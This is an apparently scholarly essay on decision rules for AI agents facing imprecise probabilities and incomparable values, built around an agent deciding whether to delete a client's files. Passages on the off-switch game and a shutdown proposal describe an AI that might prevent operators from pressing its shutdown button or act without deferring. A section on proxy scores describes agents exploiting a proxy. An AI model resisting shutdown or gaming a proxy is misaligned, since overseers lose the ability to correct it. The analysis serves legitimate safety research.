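- The *maximal extent* is the greatest distance between two distributions that both make the action best. If the credal set is a committee, this is how far apart two members' opinions can be while both still favour the action. A computer can find it with one linear program per hypothesis, each of which searches for two such distributions that differ as much as possible in the probability of that hypothesis.
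- The *uniform extent* starts from the most favourable distribution inside the region. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any one hypothesis can rise or fall, with the others absorbing the change equally, while the action stays best. A single linear program is enough to find it.

A long, thin region can have the same maximal extent as a broad one, but its uniform extent is close to zero, which may understate its size. Jansen and colleagues therefore recommend using both measures. With two hypotheses, the uniform extent is always half the maximal extent (0.15 and 0.1 in their example), so the two measures can rank actions differently only with three or more hypotheses.

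Both measures treat equal distances in probability as equally important, but the credal set gives no reason to do so. In terms of the odds on the first hypothesis, the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 runs from 1/3 to 3, and deletion is best from 1 to 3, which is three quarters of that length. In terms of the odds on the second hypothesis, keeping is best over three quarters of the length.

With two actions and two hypotheses, picking by share selects the same action as using the midpoint of the interval, because the difference between the two expected values is a straight line in *p*. With more actions, similar ones can divide a share of the interval between them, so the two methods can disagree. A compromise worth 0.55 under both hypotheses, for example, would be best at the midpoint but over only 20 per cent of the interval, compared with 40 per cent each for deletion and keeping.

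### Degrees of justification

Vinding's essay for the EA Forum competition on cluelessness proposed that one action can be better justified than another to a degree, even when maximality permits both. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) includes the judges' description of one formula for this. It divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

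This gives deletion a score of 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 against the archive, where 1 is full preference. Deletion and keeping score 0 against each other, and the electricity saving raises deletion's score to only 0.02. The risky action scores about −0.97 against the safe one, which is much more useful than knowing that both are permissible. But the sign of the score depends only on the midpoints, so choosing an action by that sign amounts to using a pessimism weight of 0.5.

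Any score of this kind faces the objection that a bare credal set contains no information beyond what all its members agree on. The commenter who raised it accepted that the agent may have other reasons for choosing, since maximality determines only what follows from expected value. Vinding replied that the edges of the set are vague, which suggests that plausibility fades gradually.

Mogensen, one of the judges, thought that whether one action should be preferred to another seemed to be a yes-or-no question, and he found it unclear what a graded answer would mean. Clifton, also a judge, thought that the boundaries of real credal sets are too fuzzy to establish even a degree of preference. He was more interested in a rule based on the midpoint of the differences between two actions, although that rule can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A.

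The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, suggested choosing an action that is uniquely best under some identifiable distribution, such as the one a person would state if forced to give numbers. An agent that would give the first hypothesis a probability of 0.6 could then delete the files. Clifton considered this very weak support for an action, because the same action may look terrible under other distributions. The risky action, for example, is uniquely best at the top of its interval but worth −9.45 at the bottom.

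### Proxy scores

Using the proxy to choose among permissible actions has some appeal, because the developers already have the score and the permissible set seems to guard against its worst errors. In the file example, the agent would delete the files, since deletion is worth 1 under the first hypothesis.

The protection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent finds a new action worth *a* under the first hypothesis and −*b* under the second. At *p* = 0.75, its expected value is 0.75*a* − 0.25*b*, which matches or exceeds deletion's 0.75 if *a* is at least 1 + *b*/3. Each extra unit of proxy score can make up for three units of loss under the other hypothesis. An action worth 5 under the first hypothesis and −12 under the second would be permissible and have the highest proxy score, even though its expected value at *p* = 0.25 is −7.75.

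A more capable agent will find more permissible actions that exploit the proxy, so over-optimisation of the proxy returns within the permissible set. Raising the upper bound on the probability that the proxy is right makes this worse. If the credal set includes certainty that the proxy is right, an action with the highest proxy score is always E-admissible, so restricting the choice to E-admissible actions offers no protection.

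### Fixed habits

Following a habit takes no calculation, and it keeps an agent from switching back and forth when it faces the same choice repeatedly. Habits can also go unnoticed. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken. Some questions gave a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer.

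Suppose a person ranks four items, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer A and D together or B and C together, because that depends on how much better A is than B and how much better C is than D. On almost every question of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty. Only a few responses presented this as an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

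This habit involves an extreme value judgement, that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for the best one. An agent with this habit would never report that it had made a selection. Adding "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option improved results on some tasks. But when the models had to work out from a partial list of comparisons whether one item ranked above another, Claude also chose this option for questions that had an answer.

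Training data may be one source of such habits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data generally have to state a preference and cannot report that two options are incomparable. Similarly, Wang points out that a record of someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't show whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking the choice over.

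### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents have two problems with choices between incomparable options, which he calls *hard choices*. They cannot recognise such choices (the Identification Problem), and even if they could, they could not form a preference between the options the way people do (the Resolution Problem).

The first argument is that neither of the two standard ways of handling several objectives identifies hard choices. One combines the objectives into a single score using fixed weights, so the agent can prefer one option or find a tie, but can never find two options incomparable. The other lists the options on the Pareto frontier. Two bundles of fruit can both be on the frontier whether a shopper is indifferent between them, finds them incomparable, or clearly prefers one. High uncertainty in a model's output doesn't identify hard choices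 either, since a tie or missing information can also cause it.

Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. This is true of an agent that ranks everything by one final score, but not of all optimisers, because an agent can test for maximality by solving only optimisation problems. If neither of two actions beats the other throughout the set and their values are not always equal, the agent has found an incomparable pair.

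### An ensemble that must agree

Wang's proposal is close to this. The agent would contain several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and faces a hard choice if the models' rankings differ. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. Wang presents the proposal as a concept and has not tested it.

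The ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Suppose it has two models, which assign the client's files the same values as the distributions with *p* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.75. Keeping the files is then worth 0.5 more than deleting them under the first model and 0.5 less under the second, so an extra 0.01 for deletion changes neither ranking. If the models used 0.49 and 0.51, any improvement above 0.02 would settle the choice. The designer must therefore decide how widely to spread the models' weights, which is the problem of choosing the width of a credal set.

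With two options, requiring unanimity is equivalent to maximality, apart from the treatment of ties. The archive example shows that the proposal is incomplete for three options. If the agent compares options in pairs, as maximality does, archiving is permissible because it is better than deletion under one model and better than keeping under the other. If the agent instead takes only the options that are best under each model, it gets deletion and keeping, which is E-admissibility for a credal set with two members. Wang describes models that produce "conflicting optimal choices", which suggests the second reading. The agent would call the choice hard under either reading, but only the first would include archiving in the permissible set.

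Pairwise comparison seems safer for a small ensemble. Comparing only each member's favourite action would exclude an archive worth 0.6 under both hypotheses, as E-admissibility does when the agent admits only pure hypotheses.

Requiring unanimity also makes the ensemble sensitive to errors. If each model independently gets an easy comparison wrong 5 per cent of the time, ten models all get it right only about 60 per cent of the time, and fifty models about 8 per cent. Most of the choices a large ensemble labels hard might then be easy ones that some model got wrong. Wang stresses that the models should represent different permissible values, not uncertainty about the correct ones, but we can't tell from their disagreement which of the two it reflects.

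### Picking and resolving

Even a perfect ensemble would not solve the Resolution Problem. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice by coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by deciding what kind of person to be. None of the selection rules does this, because an agent can apply any of them without changing what it values. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but Wang notes that people write the higher-level rules for these changes and choose their purposes.

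Wang leaves open whether AI agents should have this ability. An agent that revises its objectives might revise them in a direction nobody wanted, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. But Wang thinks the ability might be useful where handing the choice to a human is impractical and a random pick is inappropriate. Wang adds that if an AI agent could ever be accountable for a hard choice, it would need to have resolved the choice rather than merely picked an option.

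The argument for resolution is weak when an agent acts for someone else. Sartre's student could settle his choice by changing his priorities because they were his own. If the agent with the client's files deliberated until it preferred deletion, it would have changed its own objectives, but the client might still want the records.

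## Choices made one after another

An agent usually makes many choices. If it judges each one separately, it can pick a permissible action every time and still end up with a result it would have rejected at the start.

### Two bets

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition *H*, such as rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. The agent knows about both bets in advance, learns nothing about *H* in between, and cares only about money. Its probability *p* for *H* can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

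| Choice | *H* true | *H* false | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25*p* | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25*p* − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each bet is better than refusing under some of the probabilities and worse under others, so E-admissibility and maximality both allow the agent to refuse it. An agent that refuses both bets gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed 5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. An agent with an exact probability would always accept at least one, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

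The same thing can happen when the uncertainty is about values. Suppose *H* is the first hypothesis about the client with the old files, with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the bets are two jobs with these payoffs. Each job has an expected value between −3.75 and 8.75, so the agent may turn down both. It will do so if it selects the option with the best worst case.

Schervish and colleagues proved that neither rule leads to a Dutch book, but their proof doesn't cover this case, because the agent misses a sure gain rather than suffering a sure loss.

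Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets. As Elga reports, Levi saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two separate problems, and thought such a requirement would make probability judgements too rigid. This is reasonable for unrelated choices, but harder to accept when the agent knows that both bets will be offered and that their payoffs will be added together.

The agent could avoid this problem by acting on the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, at which both bets are worth taking. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. The agent would value a ticket that pays $100 if *H* is true at exactly $45, but such an exact price is hardly justified when the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability.

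### Trading down

An agent with incomparable options can also give up something it already has. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. This person may swap a pepperoni pizza for anchovy, and then the anchovy for mushroom. Both swaps are permissible, but they leave the person with a pizza they like less than the first. A series of trades like this is called a *money pump*, because a trader could profit from each round.

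The agent with the client's files can do the same. Suppose it has scheduled a deletion that also saves electricity, worth *p* + 0.01. It may switch to keeping the files, worth 1 − *p*, and then to a deletion without the saving, worth *p*. Making both switches loses 0.01 under every distribution in its credal set. If it decides each switch by tossing a fair coin, it will make both a quarter of the time.

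The possible loss grows with the width of the credal set. The difference in value between deleting and keeping, 2*p* − 1, runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the agent may pay up to 0.5 to switch in either direction. Switching and switching back can therefore cost 1, the value of a complete success, and the agent may then pay to do it again. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, switching and switching back could cost at most 0.4.

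Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences force it into from those they only allow. This one is of the second kind, since the agent could have refused either switch. The client is still at risk unless something in the agent's design makes it refuse.

### Judging whole plans

The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to complete plans instead of single acts. Elga's agent has four plans. Taking only bet A is best when *p* is at most 0.4, taking both bets is best when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only bet B is best when *p* is at least 0.6. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both at every *p*, so E-admissibility and maximality exclude it. They also exclude switching twice in the money pump, because never switching leaves the agent better off by 0.01.

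This works only if the agent sticks to its plan. Once it has refused bet A, the value of bet B alone again ranges from −7.5 to 10, so either rule, if applied at that point, would let the agent refuse B too.

Elga argues that a rational agent has no reason to stick to the plan. Suppose Sally cares only about money. In one situation she has already refused bet A, and in another nobody ever offered it to her. Taking or refusing bet B has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality must require the same of her in both. A plan would make a difference only if she disliked breaking plans, and the example assumes that she doesn't. For the same reason, Elga rejects the proposal that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not.

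This is a serious objection to a theory of perfect rationality, but a weaker one to a design for an AI agent. The designer can build in a disposition to follow plans, and has good reason to, because it prevents avoidable losses under every distribution in the set. The agent then needs no further reason of its own to follow the plan at the second bet.

Another proposal is that acting should narrow the agent's probabilities. After refusing bet A, the agent would keep only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and would then have to accept bet B. Elga replies, convincingly, that someone unsure about the weather may wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, but choosing the poncho is no evidence of rain. For an agent with a client, the proposal would be dangerous as well as odd, because an arbitrary early choice would become a belief about what the client wants.

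Planning does not change the agent's beliefs, but the agent may still behave as if it had settled on one distribution. An agent that refuses bet A and then has to accept bet B behaves like one that gives *H* a probability of at least 0.6. Every E-admissible plan fits some distribution in this way, but a maximal plan may fit none, as the archive example showed. In either case, the agent keeps its whole credal set and can use it to evaluate evidence or choices it did not foresee. It could also choose a different plan if it started again.

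Other philosophers dispute Elga's conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends a weaker requirement on sequences, which at least one imprecise theory meets but the most permissive ones violate. Seamus Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that a steady aversion to unknown odds over time is hard to justify under three recent decision rules, even though this aversion is a main reason for using imprecise probabilities.

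### Never taking less than an option already passed up

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a memory to maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if it passes two tests:

- No plan still available is better. Petersen also excludes a plan if the agent is indifferent between it and one that fails this test.
- No other plan that passes the first test was better at an earlier point.

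Suppose an agent in the money pump has switched from the deletion with the saving to keeping the files. The rule forbids it from then switching to the deletion without the saving, because never switching would have been better. It may switch back to the original deletion if that becomes available again. With Elga's bets, the rule requires an agent that has refused bet A to accept bet B.

Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never chooses a plan when a better one is available. The result holds for agents that look ahead and revise their plans at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. For agents that plan by working backwards from the last choice, it holds without this condition. The proofs assume that the agent has exact beliefs about facts but unsettled values, like the agent with the files.

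The drawback is that past choices restrict later ones. Suppose the agent passed up a deletion with a bonus of 0.4 to keep the files. It must then refuse to switch to any deletion with a smaller bonus, so in those choices it behaves exactly as if the first hypothesis had a probability of at most 0.3. Petersen calls this kind of effect *trammelling*, where repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. After enough choices, the agent might behave as if it had no incomparable options at all.

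According to Petersen, trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its future options. If a mule cannot compare hay with water, both are permissible when it sets off, even though an observer can predict which one it will reach once it starts walking. Similarly, once an agent has started on a plan, its later choices only carry out the first one.

Trammelling can occur when new options appear unexpectedly. An agent might choose keeping over the deletion with the electricity saving, and only then discover that it could switch to a plain deletion. The rule forbids the switch, although the agent never preferred keeping to a plain deletion. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling but proves a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups. The agent then always remains free to choose among the groups'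 best options.

That limit may not apply to an agent with a credal set, because its options need not fall into such groups. Across the whole interval, a deletion with a bonus of 0.6 is better than both keeping the files and a plain deletion, but the agent still cannot compare those two with each other. A narrower result of Petersen's does apply. If several options are mutually incomparable and no other option is better than any of them, the choice among them stays open.

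In the comments on the post, Wentworth objected that the rule moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks one plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen wrote the post to support a proposal by Elliott Thornley for AI systems that accept being shut down. Wentworth argued that if such a system picks a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it might then stop its operators from pressing it.

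Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a preference, since an agent offered the same options again might choose differently. He agreed that having several permissible options is not enough to make a system accept shutdown, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal deal with this. Both seem right about different things, since the agent's preferences remain incomplete, but a client who sees only one course of action does not benefit from the fact that the agent might have taken another.

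### Seidenfeld's coin

As Troffaes notes, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared maximin with E-admissibility and argued against maximin in problems with several steps. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) gives an example adapted from Seidenfeld, with essentially the same payoffs as the client's files.

Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the client. The agent can commit now, for a charge of 0.4, to deleting the files on heads and keeping them on tails. Or, for a charge of 0.35, it can wait to see the result and then choose among deleting, keeping and archiving them.

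| Course of action | Value before the charge | Value after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to following the coin | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wait, then archive | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Wait, then follow the coin | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The last course is better than the others in the table under every distribution. However, once the coin lands on heads, following it means deleting the files, and maximin selects the archive instead. The same happens on tails. A maximin agent that foresees this compares 0.05 for waiting with 0.1 for committing, so it pays the higher charge to choose before seeing the coin. Hurwicz's rule produces the same behaviour for any pessimism weight above 0.7.

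E-admissibility avoids this mistake. After the toss, it excludes the archive but permits both deleting and keeping. At every *p*, some plan that involves waiting is worth at least 0.15, so committing early is never best.

Kikuti and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning. A *resolute* agent compares all complete plans at the start and sticks to its choice. A *consequentialist* agent decides at each point, considering only what can still happen. They call a rule's choices incoherent if it later discards an action that could have been part of a permissible plan from the start. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can do this. So can interval dominance, even though it is more permissive than maximality, and Kikuti and colleagues believe they were the first to point this out. E-admissibility and maximality never discard actions in this way, and under either rule both ways of planning lead to the same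 set of plans.

An agent using either rule can therefore plan backwards. It starts with the last choices, keeps every permissible continuation, combines these into longer plans, and applies the rule again at each earlier choice. For Elga's bets, the agent keeps both accepting and refusing bet B, combines them with the options for bet A, and only then discards the plan of refusing both bets. With the coin, an agent using maximality keeps the archive after heads and after tails, but discards the plan of archiving in both cases because following the coin is worth 0.1 more.

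The agent must still remember which plans survived, because it could otherwise combine the actions that remain later into plans that it discarded at the start. The number of combinations can also grow quickly. If a chance event leads to three decisions, each with two permissible continuations, the agent has to consider eight combinations. Kikuti and colleagues nevertheless favour backward planning, because comparing every complete plan at the start is too much for an agent with limited computing power. When the designer gives separate probability bounds for each chance event, the agent only has to solve linear programs to make the comparisons.

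### Free information

An agent with an exact probability never has a reason to refuse free information, as long as gathering it changes nothing else, because it can always ignore what it learns. An agent using maximin can have such a reason, as Seidenfeld's agent does when it pays extra to avoid seeing a coin.

Under E-admissibility and maximality, the value of information depends on whether the agent judges plans or single acts. If it judges plans, it can still follow any plan that was available without the information, so under every distribution the best plan with the information is at least as good as the best plan without it.

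An agent that judges each act separately can still be better off without some information. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin and writes an instruction in a sealed note, "delete" on heads and "keep" on tails. The agent can either follow the note or archive the files. Following the unopened note is worth 0.5 whatever *p* is, so both rules require it. If the agent opens the note first, following the instruction and archiving the files are both permissible, whichever instruction it finds.

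An agent that selects the action with the best worst case will then archive the files whatever the note contains, and get 0.4 instead of 0.5. An agent that picks at random will average 0.45. Either agent, if it foresees its own behaviour, should leave the note sealed. The selection rule can produce this result, but the set-valued rules do not force it, because they also permit following the opened note.

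### Combining good policies step by step

A designer might try to avoid this planning by giving the agent a list of acceptable actions for each situation. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, study such lists for systems that advise people, such as doctors choosing among recommended treatments. They want every combination of listed actions to be nearly as good as the best policy, so they evaluate a list by assuming that the user makes the worst permitted choice at every step.

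In their example, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, two lists each meet this standard, but the list that combines them does not. To see how this can happen, suppose the best treatment is worth 20 in the first stage and 80 in the second, and using a second-choice drug lowers the value by 4 in either stage. Using it once reduces the total from 100 to 96, which is within 5 per cent of the best, but using it twice reduces it to 92, which is not. So a list can let the doctor choose between the two treatments in either stage, but not in both.

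Elga's bets have the same structure. Refusing bet A belongs to one E-admissible plan and refusing bet B to another, but under every distribution, refusing both is worse than taking both. It is therefore unsafe to choose each action separately from a list of all actions that belong to some permissible policy, even if each policy is good.

Milani Fard and Pineau also define a stricter test, and a user can freely combine the actions that pass it. An action passes only if the total would stay within the tolerance even if later choices used up their full 5 per cent. In the drug example, the test permits the second-choice drug in the second stage but not in the first. For any other list, the user has to check the whole policy. The running time of their algorithms for finding the longest acceptable list grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions.

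### Asking a rule to judge itself

Pettigrew (2023) points out in *On choosing how to choose* that arguments from money pumps and pairs of bets only show that a rule does badly in one particular sequence of choices, and the rule might make up for this elsewhere. Pettigrew therefore proposes a different test, in which an agent that doesn't know which decision it will face uses a rule to choose among decision rules. Pettigrew argues that a rule that forbids its own use cannot be correct, because it could not be impermissible to follow a correct account of what is permissible.

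Suppose, for example, that a fair coin determines which one of Elga's two bets, A or B, the agent is offered. An agent using maximin will refuse either bet, because each has a lowest expected value below zero, so using maximin has an expected value of 0. Accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected value of half of 15 − 25*p* plus half of 25*p* − 10, which is 2.5 at every *p*. If the agent uses maximin to choose its strategy in advance, it will therefore choose to accept, and so reject maximin for the later choice.

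Pettigrew's own calculations cover a much wider range of decisions, with two options, two states and payoffs equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For some credal sets, such as the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, maximin again forbids its own use, because acting on the midpoint of the interval has a higher minimum. The older maximin rule, which uses no probabilities, passes the test, but only because every rule has the same worst case. Passing is little evidence that a rule is good, since a rule that permitted everything would also pass.

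E-admissibility and maximality are harder to test because they don't determine what the agent will do. In the example with one bet, an agent follows both rules whether it tosses a coin to decide or always accepts, but the first strategy is worth 1.25 and the second is worth 2.5. Applied to whole strategies, both rules forbid the first and permit the second.

In the draft, Pettigrew assumed that an independent tie-breaker picks among the permissible options, and concluded that both rules fail. In the published version, in *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) conclude instead that set-valued rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often forbid some of the strategies that follow them, including random choice. The rules often require the agent to coordinate its picks across the decisions it might face, as an agent maximising expected value would.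 With the single bet, the permissible strategies are to accept only bet A, accept only bet B, or accept either, each of which is best for some exact value of *p*. Even an agent that will make only one choice may therefore have to act as if it had settled on one distribution.

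## Deferral as one of the options

Instead of choosing on its own between deleting, keeping and archiving the client's files, the agent could ask someone, such as the client or a colleague. Suppose that this person has the same probability of choosing correctly between deletion and keeping whichever hypothesis is true, and that asking carries a penalty, for example for the delay. Asking is then worth the same amount *v* under both hypotheses, which is the person's accuracy minus the penalty. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, *v* is 0.8.

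### When the rules permit asking

The agent can assess asking like any other action. Deletion and keeping are each worth at most 0.75 when the probability *p* of the first hypothesis lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the value *v* of asking is above 0.75, asking beats both at every *p*, as well as the archive's 0.4. If *v* is between 0.5 and 0.75, asking is best at *p* = 0.5, but deletion is still best at *p* = 0.75 and keeping at *p* = 0.25. If *v* is between 0.4 and 0.5, asking is never best, because the better of deletion and keeping is always worth at least 0.5. Asking is still maximal, though, because neither deletion nor keeping beats it at every *p*. If *v* is below 0.4, the archive beats asking.

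| Value of asking | E-admissibility permits | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.75 | asking | asking |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | asking, deletion, keeping | asking, deletion, keeping |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | deletion, keeping | asking, deletion, keeping |
| below 0.4 | deletion, keeping | deletion, keeping, archive |

Both rules can permit asking without requiring it. If the human is right 80 per cent of the time and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, *v* is 0.7, and both rules also permit the agent to delete the files without consulting anyone. Which permitted action it takes depends on its selection rule. An agent that picks the action with the best worst case will ask, while one that follows a proxy favouring deletion will delete. A designer could make the agent ask automatically in such cases, but that would be an additional instruction.

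Widening the credal set weakens the duty to ask. An agent that puts the probability at exactly 0.5 must ask whenever *v* is above 0.5. If its interval is instead 0.5 plus or minus *d*, it must ask only when *v* is above 0.5 + *d*. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, it never has to ask, because *v* cannot exceed 1. The agent that knows least about the client therefore has the weakest duty to consult anyone, which is odd for rules designed to handle ignorance.

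The option of asking does help rule out dangerous actions. In the earlier example, both rules permitted a risky action worth 1 or −10 alongside a safe action worth 0 when the good hypothesis had a probability between 0.05 and 0.92. Suppose the agent can also ask a human who judges the action correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that asking lowers the payoff by 0.05. Asking is then worth 1.9*p* − 1.05, where *p* is now the probability of the good hypothesis, and the risky action is worth 11*p* − 10. Asking is better whenever *p* is below about 0.98, so both rules now permit only asking and the safe action. This protection disappears if the interval includes certainty in the good hypothesis.

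### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an uncertain agent will defer. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value *U* to a human. It can act and get *U*, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when *U* is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off, so the robot gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger. On average, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

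*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is unsure whether Alice would like an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

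The argument changes if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

incentive to wait = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *q*

Here *r* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *q* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about *U* strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, as long as the human is more likely to approve better actions. A robot that is certain of *U* should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car that is certain it should take a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on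 only five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible won't fix the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Three moves and three propositions

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, recast the argument so that the agent has to learn what the human values. They extended this work in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The human first sends a message, which is a list of choices between options. From these choices the agent estimates the value of every option, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It then looks for a new option that might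 improve on the status quo, and has three moves:

- Act: carry out the new option.
- Do nothing: leave the status quo in place.
- Defer: let the human either approve the new option or switch the agent off, which leaves the status quo in place.

The human is rational if they always choose the option they value more. Otherwise they are "bounded-rational", or error-prone. The three main propositions differ in how the human errs and in whether they have one utility function or several.

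| Human | Agent | Proposition 1: one utility, random errors | Proposition 3: one utility, close options look alike | Proposition 5: several utilities, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | certain | nothing beats deferral | nothing beats deferral | nothing beats deferral |
| error-prone | certain | deferral is never best | another move beats deferral if the options look alike | another move always beats deferral |
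| rational | uncertain | deferral is always best | deferral is always best | nothing beats deferral |
| error-prone | uncertain | depends on the expected payoffs | depends on the expected payoffs and on a choice between two tests | depends on the case |

The argument for Proposition 1 compares a rational human with an error-prone one. A rational human always picks the better of the two options, so deferring to one does at least as well on average as committing to either option. An error-prone human sometimes picks the worse option, so an agent that already knows which is better gains nothing by deferring and does worse on average. If the human makes errors, the agent will therefore defer only if it is uncertain which option is better, although uncertainty alone is not enough.

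A corollary adds a penalty for communication. An agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human, because it would be penalised for asking a question whose answer it already knows. An uncertain agent facing a rational human defers only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. In the hotel example the gain is 8. If Rob instead thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 before the penalty, so a penalty above 0.5 stops Rob from asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise the agent for sending messages.

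They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function that they used to produce 30 noisy preferences. They then calculated the agent's best move under four ways of learning from those preferences. One method kept only the single most likely utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and an agent using it never deferred. The other three kept track of uncertainty with varying precision. Agents using them sometimes deferred, and all three methods led to similar decisions. The simulation illustrates Proposition 1 more than it tests it, since an agent with a single estimate cannot gain by deferring to an error-prone human. Even a rough approximation of the uncertainty was enough to produce deferral, which is the more useful finding.

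### The minimum or the maximum

In Proposition 3 the human makes no random errors but can't distinguish options whose values are close. Suppose a new filing system has an 80 per cent chance of being 2 better than the current one and a 20 per cent chance of being 5 worse. The client can't detect differences of 2 or less. Adopting the system immediately is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, and doing nothing is worth 0.

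If the agent defers, the client will reject the bad system but can't judge the good one. Benavoli and colleagues treat this inability as choosing both options, so the payoff is a set containing both values, minus a penalty for imprecision. If the penalty is negligible, deferral has two expected payoffs, 1.6 and 0.

They give two tests for whether deferral is optimal. The test they associate with maximality requires deferral's smaller payoff to be at least as high as the best payoff from the other moves, while the one they associate with E-admissibility requires this only of its larger payoff. Here deferral pays 0 or 1.6 and the best other move pays 0.6, so the agent acts immediately under the first test and defers under the second.

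Using the minimum for the result of asking is equivalent to a pessimism weight of 1, and using the maximum is equivalent to a weight of 0. The agent would defer at weights up to 0.625 and act without asking at higher weights. The more pessimistic agent doesn't consult the client, because its pessimism is about what the client will do. A designer who set a high weight to make the agent cautious would instead make it act without asking.

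The two tests also don't quite match the two rules. Neither deferral nor immediate action is better under both payoffs, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit deferral here without requiring it. The test with the maximum checks whether the rules permit deferral. The test with the minimum checks whether deferral is at least as good as the other moves in every case, which is close to checking whether the rules require it.

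### Forcing people to choose

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also shows how a rational person can look error-prone under the usual practice of making people rank options they can't compare.

Suppose the client cares about both space and records. Deletion is worth 1 for space and 0 for records, and keeping is worth 0 for space and 1 for records. If forced to choose, the client gives space and records weights that sum to 1, but these weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. The client picks deletion when the weight on space is above 0.5 and keeping otherwise. If that weight averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the client picks deletion about 84 per cent of the time.

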